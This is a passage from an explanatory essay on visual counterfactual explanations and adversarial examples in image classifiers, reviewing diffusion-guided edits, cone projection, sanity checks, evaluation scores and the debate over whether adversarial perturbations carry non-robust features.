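An edit shows one image that the classifier assigns to the target class. To say that the classifier has learned the class, we would also want to know about the other images it accepts. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried to measure how large this set is in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (preprint, March 2026). For each class, they considered all images that a network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient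 of the class's log-probability until the probability passed 0.9.

They measured the size of the set by the number of directions in which the samples vary. One of their measures is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

If ten directions have equal variance and the others have none, this gives 10²/10 = 10. When a few directions have most of the variance, the result is close to the number of those directions.

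CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values. Photographs of one class had a participation ratio of about 10, while the images that a standard network accepted as members of the class had a ratio of about 3,060. On ImageNet, the ratios were about 20 and more than 130,000. Since volume typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues describe the mismatch as exponential. They also tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, on a string of random letters. The set of images that matched the string was about as large as the set that matched "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise.

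Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio fell as robustness rose, but for the most robust ones it was still about 250, 25 times the figure for photographs. The samples matter more to the argument from realism. Those shown from a network that kept 43% accuracy under attack were unrecognisable for every class. In samples from a network that kept 71%, the researchers could recognise a horse, a dog and a deer, all from classes with unusually low ratios, but samples from most other classes still looked like noise.

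This seems to conflict with the convincing edits that Tsipras and colleagues obtained from their own robust CIFAR-10 networks, but those edits began with photographs and used up a large perturbation budget, whereas the samples began with noise and stopped as soon as the network was confident. Evidently, a robust network can be used to turn a photograph of a dog into a convincing cat and can also classify a patch of static as a cat with at least 90% confidence. The edited photographs alone therefore give a much too favourable impression of what the network classifies as a cat.

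The comparison with people is less secure than the measurements of the networks. Salvatore and colleagues used the photographs in the datasets to stand for what people recognise, without showing any images to participants. This set is certainly too small, because people also recognise cats in drawings, negatives, and very noisy photographs, none of which CIFAR-10 contains. Including such images would raise the figure for people, perhaps by a lot, but probably wouldn't close the gap for standard networks, whose samples look like static. For the most robust networks, the size of the gap remains uncertain until someone samples the images that people accept as well as the ones that networks accept.

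## Realism that comes from an image generator or a second classifier

The argument from realism depends on the algorithm computing the edit from the classifier alone. Many recent visual counterfactuals instead come from a diffusion model, an image generator trained on a large collection of photographs, and the classifier being explained only guides it. Some methods also use the gradients of a second classifier. If such an edit gives a dog convincing whiskers, the whiskers could have come from any of the three networks.

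### How a classifier steers a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The training algorithm mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε in proportions that depend on a step number t:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises to its maximum T, so the last image is almost pure noise. A network learns to estimate the noise in xₜ. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, drawing the next image from a normal distribution whose mean μ and covariance Σ depend on the current image.

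Without further input, this produces a random picture of the kind in the training data. Classifier guidance shifts the mean at each step to

μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y′ | xₜ),

where p(y′ | xₜ) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class and s sets the strength of the push. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, describe two methods, DVCE and DiME, that use guidance to edit an existing photograph. The procedure is roughly as follows:

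1. Add noise to the photograph up to about the halfway step, T/2. This destroys the fine detail but leaves much of the rough layout.
2. Estimate the clean image behind the current noisy one.
3. Run the explained classifier on that estimate and compute the gradient for the target class, usually with extra terms that penalise distance from the original.
4. Let the diffusion model propose a slightly less noisy image, and shift the proposal along the gradient.
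5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

The second step is there because most classifiers have never seen heavily noised images, and their gradients on such images are of little use. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, explain that DiME gets its clean image by running a complete inner denoising process at every step. Their own method, FastDiME, takes the network's estimate of the noise, ε̄, and solves the mixing formula for the photograph:

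x̄ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̄) / √ᾱₜ.

The number of operations then grows linearly, not quadratically, with the number of steps, and they report a twentyfold speedup over comparable methods.

At every step the diffusion model also makes the picture more like the photographs it was trained on. This removes much of the speckle that an ordinary attack on a standard classifier leaves, but it can also add features. Suppose the classifier recognises cats only by their whiskers. Its gradient adds whiskers, and the diffusion model may then add pointed ears, because its training photographs show whiskers mostly on cats. The ears then come from the diffusion model's training data, and the classifier's output might not depend on them.

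Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, object to generator-based counterfactuals on these grounds and try to tie the generator more closely to the classifier. In the space of features from the classifier's last layer before the logits, they find a point just across the boundary between the two classes, then train a generator to produce an image with those features. When they also trained it to keep the edited image close to the original, the generator began to add invisible noise that fooled the classifier, so using a generator doesn't rule out adversarial perturbations either. They replaced that requirement with one that keeps the relative distances between images similar to the relative distances between their features. But very different images can have the same features, and the training also rewards the generator for images that a separate network classifies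 as real, which still influences what the viewer sees.

### Cone projection

The gradients of a standard classifier are noisy even on clean images. To address this, DVCE, which Maximilian Augustin and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a separate robust classifier. As Väth and colleagues describe it, the method replaces the explained classifier's gradient with the robust classifier's gradient, projected onto a cone of 30° around the explained classifier's gradient. The projection leaves the robust gradient unchanged if it is already within the cone, and otherwise moves it to the nearest direction on the cone's edge.

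In a two-pixel image, for example, the explained classifier's gradient might be (1, 0) and the robust classifier's (0, 1). The nearest direction in the cone is then (cos 30°, sin 30°), or about (0.87, 0.50). A step of length 0.2 in that direction changes the first pixel by 0.17 and the second by 0.10. The explained classifier's score rises by 0.17, slightly less than the 0.20 it would gain along its own gradient. The change to the second pixel comes entirely from the robust classifier and adds nothing to that score.

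In a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, the first part could be speckle and the second could be a leopard's spots. The speckle would raise the score, but the diffusion model would smooth it until it was barely visible, and the viewer would see the spots. How often this happens depends on the angle between the two gradients. With that many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to 90° apart, so if the explained classifier has learned nothing, we should expect an angle close to the right angle in the example.

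### An untrained network with recognisable edits

Väth and colleagues tested that case. They made counterfactuals for seven ImageNet classifiers:

- an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with an accuracy of 57.9%;
- AlexNet, an early deep network, with 63.3%;
- the encoder of a U-Net, trained on noisy images;
- ConvNeXt and Swin, two much larger networks, with 87.8% and 87.3%;
- SimCLR, a network that learned its features without labels, with 74.2%;
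- an AlexNet with random weights that nobody had trained.

They took 50 photographs from each of six classes and edited every photograph towards eleven target classes, with and without cone projection and with and without the clean-image estimate. This made 92,400 edits in all. Their main results cover the most closely related target for each class, such as cheetah to leopard or mashed potato to carbonara. For each set of edits, they measured the flip rate towards the target class. They also used the other classifiers as oracle classifiers, which stand in for a human judge, and recorded how many edited images each one assigned to the target class.

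| Explained classifier | Flip rate with cone projection | Flip rate without | Assigned to target by oracles, with cone projection | Assigned to target by oracles, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 98% | 32–43% | 3–10% |
| U-Net encoder | 99% | 95% | 36–57% | 5–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 83% | 28–54% | 1–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 71% | 30–64% | 1–28% |
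| SimCLR | 45% | 57% | 7–20% | 1–3% |
| Untrained AlexNet | 0% | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% |

(Väth and colleagues give the results without cone projection as rounded differences, so those figures may be off by a point. SimCLR and the untrained network did not serve as oracles for these ranges.)

The edits never changed the untrained network's decision to the target class, but the oracles assigned between 14% and 23% of them to that class. Without cone projection, the oracles assigned almost none of them to it. The photographs and the diffusion model were the same in both conditions, and only the use of the robust classifier's gradient changed. The untrained network has no information about leopards, so the recognisable features must therefore have come from the robust classifier, although the method presents the images as explanations of another network. Leaving out the clean-image estimate instead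 made almost no difference to the untrained network's results, which supports the same conclusion.

The robust ResNet-50 was not an independent oracle, because it also supplied the gradients for the cone projection. It assigned 21% of the untrained network's edits to the target class, and that figure partly reflects its own gradients. The other four oracles had no part in making the edits, and their figures span the full range from 14% to 23%.

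The results for the trained classifiers are harder to interpret. Without cone projection, ConvNeXt's flip rate fell only from 95% to 83%, while the oracles' figures fell from 28–54% to 1–20%. The projection therefore had much more effect on whether other networks recognised the result than on whether the edits changed ConvNeXt's decision. It may partly have brought out features that ConvNeXt does use but that are hard to see in a noisy gradient. The oracles' results can't show whether it did, because the oracles would recognise a leopard's spots whichever network supplied them. The untrained network is more informative because it has no learned features to bring out.

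Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every edit that the explained classifier doesn't assign to the target class. This would remove all the untrained network's edits. But it wouldn't help in the two-pixel example, where the label can flip because of the first pixel while the viewer looks at the second.

They also warn that researchers often show hand-picked examples, and their own main results use the most favourable target classes. When they edited the photographs towards the remaining targets, many of which had little to do with the original class, Swin's flip rate fell from 90% to 55%. The oracles recognised only about half of the edits made with the robust ResNet-50.

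### The weight-randomisation test

Comparing against an untrained network is a version of a test that Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed for heatmaps, also called saliency maps, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the map each time. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal, as plain gradient maps did. Maps from guided backpropagation, which lets only positive signals through on the way back to the input, hardly changed when the upper layers became random, and they still traced the object's outline. The paper points out that an edge detector makes similar pictures without any classifier.

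Later researchers questioned how much the test proves. In 2021, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that the choice of tasks had confounded the results. They used simple tasks of their own to show that some apparent failures might be due to the task and not the explanation method. In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues added two objections. Uninformative noise scores very well on the test, because two maps of random noise never look alike. Also, when only the upper layers are randomized, channels that were strongly active in the lower layers still tend to contribute strongly to the output, so even a good map should stay partly the same.

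The last objection doesn't apply to the untrained AlexNet, since all of its layers were random, but the objection about noise does. A counterfactual method that added only speckle would pass the test because the oracles would have nothing to recognise. A method that passes may therefore still be unfaithful, although one that fails is clearly getting its content from somewhere other than the classifier.

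### What the usual scores measure

Researchers rarely run such a test and usually report automatic scores instead. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, examined many of the common ones and proposed the last two in this list:

- Flip rate: it shows how often the label changed, but it can't tell a painted leopard from invisible speckle.
- Fréchet Inception Distance (FID): the realism score mentioned earlier, computed from the means μ and covariances Σ of each set's features as ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½). Because it compares whole sets, it can't detect that an edited image has nothing to do with its own original.
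- Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS): the difference between two images' activations, patch by patch, inside a pre-trained network. It matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do, but it can't tell a small meaningful change from a small meaningless one.
- Oracle score: the share of edited images to which the explained classifier and an oracle classifier give the same label. It can't detect whether the explained classifier uses the features that the oracle recognises.
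- Label Variation Score: a measure for data with several labels per image. For each label, a separate classifier gives its probabilities before and after the edit, and the score is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. If an edit adds makeup to a face, the score for "lipstick" may rise too, but the score for "smiling" should stay low. It misses changes to anything that nobody has labelled, and it doesn't show in which direction a probability moved.

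Another fault of the oracle score is that it counts any agreement between the two classifiers as a success, even when both leave the edited image in its original class. Väth and colleagues therefore use the share of edits that the oracle assigns to the target class.

FID can also be misleading. Both Väth and colleagues and Hvilshøj and colleagues compute it between the original images and their edited versions, so a method that changed nothing would get a perfect score of 0. This may explain why the untrained network's edits scored surprisingly well on realism and closeness in the study by Väth and colleagues. Their FID of 1.18 was almost the same as the trained AlexNet's 1.16 and better than the robust ResNet-50's 1.87, and their LPIPS of 0.26 was the lowest, and therefore the best, of all seven classifiers.

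Hvilshøj and colleagues compared three methods. The first used gradient descent with a penalty on the size of the change, and its edits were tiny and looked much like adversarial perturbations. The second added guidance from an autoencoder, but its edits usually looked no better. The third used an invertible network, which can both classify and generate images, and made large changes that people could easily understand.

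On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the gradient method's tiny changes scored better than the invertible network's edits on several measures. Their combined L1 and L2 distance was 16, against 99 for the invertible network, and their FID was 25, against 38. But the oracle agreed with the explained classifier on only 48% of the gradient method's edits, compared with 92% of the invertible network's. On photographs of faces, the readable edits had better FID, but two other realism scores, both based on how well autoencoders reconstruct an image, were nearly the same for all three methods and slightly better for the tiny changes.

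The oracle score was a rather unreliable safeguard. On the faces, the gradient method scored 83% and the invertible network 90%, a small gap for edits that look so different. On MNIST, Hvilshøj and colleagues shifted the range of the pixel values, trained a new oracle, and rescored the edits. The gradient method's score fell from 73% to 48%, although the edits and the classifier they explained were the same. The researchers also note that the invertible network's edits explain that network itself, while the other two methods' edits explain an ordinary network, so the scores do not show which method is better.

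### Whether the edit flips a copy of the classifier

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, compare the explained classifier with a copy of itself. They train the copy by distillation, meaning that it learns to reproduce the first network's outputs, and they start it from different random weights. The non-adversarial rate is

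(edits that flip both networks) / (edits that flip the explained classifier).

If 90 of 100 edits flip the classifier and 63 of those 90 also flip the copy, the flip rate is 90% and the non-adversarial rate is 63/90, or 70%.

A distilled copy is a fairer comparison than an oracle trained separately on the labels. If the explained classifier uses blue sky to recognise horses, a copy trained on its outputs will probably do the same, so an edit that changes the sky can pass. Edits that work only because of quirks in the explained classifier's weights should fail.

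The non-adversarial rate distinguishes between methods that have similar flip rates. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to detect smiles in photographs that had a mark like a copyright tag in one corner, placed so that it correlated with smiling. DiME flipped the classifier's decision for 88.5% of the images, but only 12.4% of those edits also flipped the copy's decision, which is about 11% of all the images. The researchers' own method, SCE, had a flip rate of 94% and a non-adversarial rate of 100%. However, the non-adversarial rate leaves out the images that a method fails to flip. On a synthetic set of grey squares, a method called ACE scored 100% after flipping only 3.4% of the images.

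The comparison also favours SCE, because the non-adversarial rate checks edits on a distilled network and SCE searches for its edits on another one. SCE first distils a smoother surrogate of the explained classifier, partly by training it on adversarial examples, and then follows the surrogate's gradient until the explained classifier's prediction changes. Without the surrogate, SCE's flip rate on the squares fell from 100% to 2%. SCE's edits therefore depend on a second, smoother classifier, as those made with cone projection do. SCE's second classifier is a much better source of gradients because it was trained to imitate the explained one, though its gradients may still differ from the original's.

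*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, by Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), uses the rate again and describes the rate's main weakness. A pattern that fools every network trained on the same data passes the test without showing anything meaningful. SCE scored 96.5% on a task of recognising blond hair, compared with 82.7% for the paper's new method, DiDAE. But in a random sample of edits, SCE had often covered the faces with masks and textures. An older method based on a diffusion autoencoder scored 95.4%, with edits that changed hair colour and gender together.

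In the 2026 paper, Bender and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a different measure, which they call gain. They use the edits to help retrain a classifier that was trained on biased data, then calculate how much of its remaining error on balanced photographs disappears. On the blond-hair task, DiDAE's gain was 35.5%, SCE's was 23.4% in a single run, and the autoencoder's averaged 5.0% but varied widely between runs. A high gain is harder to get by accident, because a transferable but meaningless pattern is unlikely to help with retraining. But gain depends on a teacher, either a person or another classifier, to decide which edits changed only an irrelevant feature. It also measures how useful a whole set of edits is, so it can't show whether any particular edit describes the classifier accurately. Bender and colleagues left out FID and LPIPS, arguing that FID judges a set of images instead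 of one explanation and that measuring closeness to the original rewards many small changes scattered over the picture.

A more basic objection to all of the scores that rely on agreement is that they can penalise an edit for revealing something peculiar to the classifier. Suppose that one hospital's classifier, through some accident of its training, treats a small bright dot as a sign of a tumour. The hospital needs to see an edit that adds the dot. But an oracle would still classify the edited image as healthy, and perhaps the distilled copy would too, so the edit would score zero. A method that replaced every image with the same typical picture of a tumour would get nearly full marks for any accurate classifier while revealing nothing about it.

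Väth and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the low oracle figures shouldn't count against the counterfactual method, because most of the classifiers may rely on features that don't really determine the class. A low figure could also mean that the method found a sensitivity that the classifier never uses on natural images. Agreement between classifiers can't distinguish these two cases. It is better understood as a useful measure of how widely other networks share a sensitivity than as a grade for the explanation.

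### Counterfactuals without a generator

A more direct way to avoid borrowed realism is to do without the other networks. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, take the material for their edits from images that the classifier has already labelled as diseased. For each of those images they find in advance a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the label when a mask covers the rest. To edit an image that the classifier labels healthy, their algorithm then does the following:

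1. Find the diseased image closest to it in L2 distance.
2. List the distinct pixel values in that image's stored set, in order of size.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the position of the stored set or wherever a clinician chooses.
4. Move every pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier again.
5. Keep moving further along the list until the label changes or the edited image is too far from the original. In the latter case, try a larger rectangle.
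6. Smooth the edges of the successful edit.

The procedure trains no additional network and gives the same result every time. It also lets a clinician ask whether changing one particular part of the anatomy would be enough.

Kelly and colleagues argue that the most informative edit isn't necessarily the most realistic. Someone auditing a classifier wants to know what it will classify as disease, which may be a small alteration that looks nothing like a tumour to a doctor. An image generator that turns the alteration into a plausible tumour would hide what the audit should find. Bender and colleagues (2025) likewise say that a crude edit that clearly shows which features a classifier uses is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't. I think of this view as the reverse of the argument from realism, because it implies that a convincing picture can be a reason for suspicion.

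They tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative. An edit succeeded if it changed the label and stayed within a set distance of the original. The best version of the method used pixel sets that were both sufficient and necessary for the label. It succeeded on 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and on 67% of the skin images within 0.48. At those limits it did better than two image generators, a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network. With looser limits on the skin images, both generators succeeded more often, but largely by changing the picture a great deal.

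The adversarial network's edited images also resembled one another much more than the original images did. Kelly and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned to turn every image into roughly the same diseased picture. Such a picture reliably changes the classifier's decision but gives very little information about the image the clinician asked about.

These results show that the edits work and are small, but they are weaker evidence that the edits are faithful. The algorithm copies brightness values but not their arrangement, so it loses the shape and texture of the tumour in the other image. A flip therefore shows that a patch of those values in that place is enough to change the label, but something else may have made the classifier label the other image as diseased. The measure of success also rewards the closest edit that changes the label, so an ordinary adversarial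 attack would probably score very well. Kelly and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison, so it isn't clear how much their edits gain from using the stored pixel sets.

They acknowledge that the method depends on having a varied collection of diseased images, since it can't offer changes that the collection doesn't contain. They also leave it to future work to test whether clinicians can use the edits to audit a classifier.

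## What perturbations that look like noise can reveal

A small perturbation computed from a standard classifier usually looks like faint static, and most of the methods described so far try to replace it with something a person can recognise. But the static can contain patterns that predict the label, even when a person recognises nothing in it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained new classifiers on perturbed images whose labels matched the perturbation instead of the visible object, and these classifiers could label ordinary photographs.

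### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature very broadly, as any function f that turns an image into a number. They scale it so that over the whole dataset its average is 0 and its average square is 1. For a label y of +1 or −1, they give three definitions:

- A feature is ρ-useful if the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ, where ρ is above 0.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if the average is still at least γ, with γ above 0, when an attacker chooses the allowed perturbation δ that makes y · f(x + δ) as small as possible for each image.
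- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of 0 or more.

In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If an attacker can change each input by 0.08, its usefulness falls only to 0.82. The average of the 10,000 weak features equals 0.04 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Dividing this average by √(0.04² + 0.01²), or about 0.041, puts it on the required scale, where its usefulness is 0.97. The same attacker can change the 0.04 to −0.04, which changes the usefulness to −0.97, so the average is useful but not robustly useful.

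Human vision isn't part of the definitions. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, so it favors visible features such as ears or a tail over invisible ones only if the visible ones predict the label better.

### Training on relabelled perturbations

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following test:

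1. Train a standard classifier on the original training images.
2. Choose a target class for each image, either at random or by a fixed rule that always picks the next class on the list.
3. Perturb the image towards the target class with 100 steps of projected gradient descent. The L2 budget is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, the version with merged classes that Tsipras and colleagues also used.
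4. Label the perturbed image with the target class and discard the true label.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels alone.
6. Test the new classifier on unaltered test images with their true labels.

A budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person looking through the new training set would see ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels.

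On CIFAR-10, the new classifier labelled 63.3% of the clean test images correctly when trained with random targets and 43.7% when trained with fixed ones. Guessing would get 10%, and ordinary training gets 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, it got 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. Dog breeds make up 118 of that dataset's 203 original classes, so accuracy on it probably depends heavily on how well the classifier recognises dogs.

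The fixed rule gives lower accuracy than random targets, but its results are stronger evidence. In CIFAR-10's list, "cat" follows "bird" and "deer" follows "cat", so the new training set contains birds labelled "cat" and cats labelled "deer". A classifier that learned from the visible animals would call every clean cat a deer and score close to zero. To label a clean cat correctly, it has to use something the attack added to the pictures of birds. With random targets, the visible animal is unrelated to the new label and can't mislead the classifier in this way, so even a faint visible trace of the target class could help.

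Ilyas and colleagues also scored the classifier trained on the fixed-target set against the shifted labels, where a clean cat counts as "deer". It matched only 16.2% of them, so it had mostly ignored the visible objects, even though those objects predicted its training labels well. When the team made the perturbations from a robust classifier instead, the newly trained classifier matched 65.5% of the shifted labels and only 5.8% of the true ones. A robust classifier seldom changes its answer under such a small budget, so its perturbations contained little information about the target, although the same kind of network gives recognisable pictures when the budget is large.

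Accuracy was similar on a second set of test photographs that other researchers had collected later, at 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones, so it probably did not come from tuning the training to one set of test images.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explain why the result is evidence about the data. Suppose a classifier gave a large weight to a quirk unrelated to the labels of clean photographs. An attack could exploit the quirk, and a new classifier could learn it from the perturbed images, but that classifier would then do no better than guessing on clean photographs. Since the new classifiers did much better, the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the label in clean photographs.

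### Robust features in the perturbation

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the new classifier could also learn from faint traces of robust features that the attack adds, too weak to notice but consistent enough over thousands of images to learn from. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can move it by 0.1. With random targets, the images labelled "cat" are half cats, now at 1.1, and half dogs, now at −0.9. Their average is 0.1, while the images labelled "dog" average −0.1, so the attack has weakly correlated a robust feature with the new labels. If the targets are fixed so that cats become "dog" and dogs become "cat", the images labelled "cat" are all dogs at −0.9, and the feature is strongly associated with the wrong class.

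To measure the leak, Goh took ten linear features from a robust linear classifier of CIFAR-10 and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. When trained on the random-target set, it labelled 23.5% of the clean test images correctly. Goh compares this with the full network's 88% accuracy and concludes that leaked robust features can explain at least 23.5 of those points. However, the 88% is for Restricted ImageNet, and the corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. Guessing gets 10% right, so on CIFAR-10 the leak accounts for about 13 of the 53 points above guessing. Goh calls the estimate a weak lower bound because features from a robust deep network might leak more.

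With the fixed-target set, the same features gave only 6.81% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, as we should expect if the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh found no evidence of a leak in this set and thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the set partly to avoid such a leak. The random-target figures therefore overstate what non-robust features contribute, but the fixed-target result still stands.

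Goh's other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), describes a flaw in the definitions. Suppose a robust feature r always equals the label, and a meaningless feature s is independent of the label but can be changed by 10 with a small perturbation. Their scaled sum, (r + s)/√2, has a usefulness of 1/√2, or about 0.71. An attacker can make that usefulness strongly negative by changing s, so the sum counts as a useful, non-robust feature. But all of its predictive value comes from r, which may be as visible as a pair of ears.

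Fixed targets rule out this explanation too, though the definition does not. An attack on the mixed feature would change s and leave r showing the original animal. A new classifier could then learn nothing useful from s, and would learn from r to predict the shifted label. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the experiment supports a stronger conclusion than their definition covers. Someone reading edited images therefore can't conclude that the predictive part of a feature is invisible just because the feature is called "non-robust".

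### Perturbations that teach a new classifier nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that change a classifier's decision without passing the retraining test. The method starts with ten more networks that learned the same task from different random weights. For an image x with true label y and target t, it searches within the budget for the x′ that minimises

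L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y),

where f is the attacked network and the fᵢ are the ten others. The first term pushes f towards the target, and the second keeps the other networks on the true label.

Nakkiran's perturbations hardly transferred to a newly trained network. With an L2 budget, they made it choose the target class 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary perturbations. Both kinds fooled the original network more than 99% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target version of the retraining test on CIFAR-10.

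| Perturbations in the training set | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, standard classifier, L2 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, robust classifier, L2 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, maximum change | 23.7% | 40.4% |
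| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, maximum change | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new networks learned almost nothing about the target classes from the non-transferring perturbations. Instead, they learned to associate the visible objects with the wrong labels. Whether a perturbation contains learnable features therefore depends on how the attacker searches for it, even when the classifier and photographs stay the same.

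Engstrom and colleagues write that networks trained on the fixed-target set prefer the non-robust features to the visible ones. This was true with their own ordinary attack, but the preference was much weaker with Nakkiran's, which used an L2 budget of 2.5, five times theirs. With Nakkiran's maximum-change budget the preference disappeared, and accuracy was 40.4% on the shifted labels and 23.7% on the true ones. The new network still learned something from the ordinary perturbations in both cases, but how strongly it favours them seems to vary a good deal with the attack.

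The ten extra networks make Nakkiran's perturbations harder to interpret. Requiring those networks to keep predicting the true label may have added faint features of the original class, which would cancel any features of the target. The perturbations might then contain useful patterns for both classes rather than for neither. Either way, they can't be used to show what the target class looks like, since even a network trained on thousands of them didn't learn to recognize that class.

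A simpler example avoids this problem. Nakkiran made images that were almost all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 reversed this network's decision for almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped the training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The weakness therefore came from memorising wrong labels and did not reflect any real difference between the black and white images.

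Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing faults in training would therefore not remove the problem. They also saw support for their view in the finding that networks failed to learn from perturbations that did not transfer. In the original study, they had trained five kinds of network on one fixed-target set, and the kinds that learned most from it were also those the same attack fooled most often.

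The learnable features in a perturbation also depend on the classifier under attack. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) repeats the retraining test and finds fewer such features in perturbations from classifiers with thicker boundaries, meaning that the classifier's output changes more gradually between classes. The paper suggests that attacks on these classifiers move in a more random direction, but leaves the mechanism to future work.

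### Other ways of training

A pattern may help a network that learns from labels and be of little use to any other kind. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that somebody has tied to a label in the training data. A classifier can score well by using the mark, but the mark tells it nothing about the object. They argue that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training, and they tested four:

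- supervised learning, which uses labels;
- contrastive learning, which learns to give two altered copies of one image similar internal descriptions;
- masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of an image;
- diffusion, which removes noise.

They used another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues instead of the relabelled perturbations. It starts from a randomly chosen photograph and alters it until its activations in a network's last hidden layer match those of a different, labelled photograph. With a robust network, the result contains mainly robust features of the labelled photograph, while with a standard network it contains mainly non-robust ones and still looks like the starting photograph. In the original study, ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10 images of these two kinds gave accuracies of 85.4% and 87.7% respectively, so the two were about equally useful for that purpose.

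For each dataset, Li and colleagues used four methods to train networks on two sets of images, one with robust features and one with non-robust features. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal representation of the images and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on the original photographs. Each set's score was the lowest of its four ratios. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On a small version of ImageNet, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

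The experiment is less decisive than the title suggests. Each image in the non-robust set is a photograph unrelated to its label, with a faint pattern on top. A method that learns without labels probably preserves little of the pattern, because the photograph accounts for nearly everything the method has to compare or reconstruct. The linear classifier then has to predict the label from what the method preserved. Its scores may be low because these methods discarded the pattern, even if the pattern does predict the label.

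Li and colleagues also made non-robust sets from networks trained in the other three ways. Contrastive learning reached 60.0% accuracy on the set from a contrastive network, while supervised learning reached 18.7%, so each kind of training seems to have its own non-robust features. Attacks also transferred badly between kinds of training, although they transferred well between different supervised networks. The division isn't absolute, however, since perturbations computed from a contrastive loss reduced a classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, and a simplified version of that loss reduced it to 33.2%.

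If the goal is to explain a supervised classifier, it doesn't matter much whether its features would also help a diffusion model, because a shortcut that only supervised classifiers take may be just what the explanation should reveal. Still, the results of Li and colleagues are a reason not to assume that non-robust features describe the object in any general sense.

### Features that share directions

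None of this explains why a perturbation that contains useful features would look like static. Two recent papers offer an explanation based on superposition. Researchers often describe a layer's activations as a sum of directions, one for each feature, each scaled by how much of that feature the image contains. If a layer has fewer dimensions than the network has features, the directions can't all be at right angles. In superposition, the network represents some features with overlapping directions and can still recover each of them approximately, because few features are present at once. The overlap causes interference, which means that activating one feature also changes the measured strength of the features it overlaps with.

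A layer with two dimensions and three classes shows how an attack can exploit this. The direction for "dog" is (1, 0), for "cat" (0, 1) and for "truck" (−0.6, 0.8). The network multiplies each class's direction by the evidence for that class and adds up the results. The score for a class is the dot product of this sum with the class's direction. An image with evidence for only one class always gets the right label.

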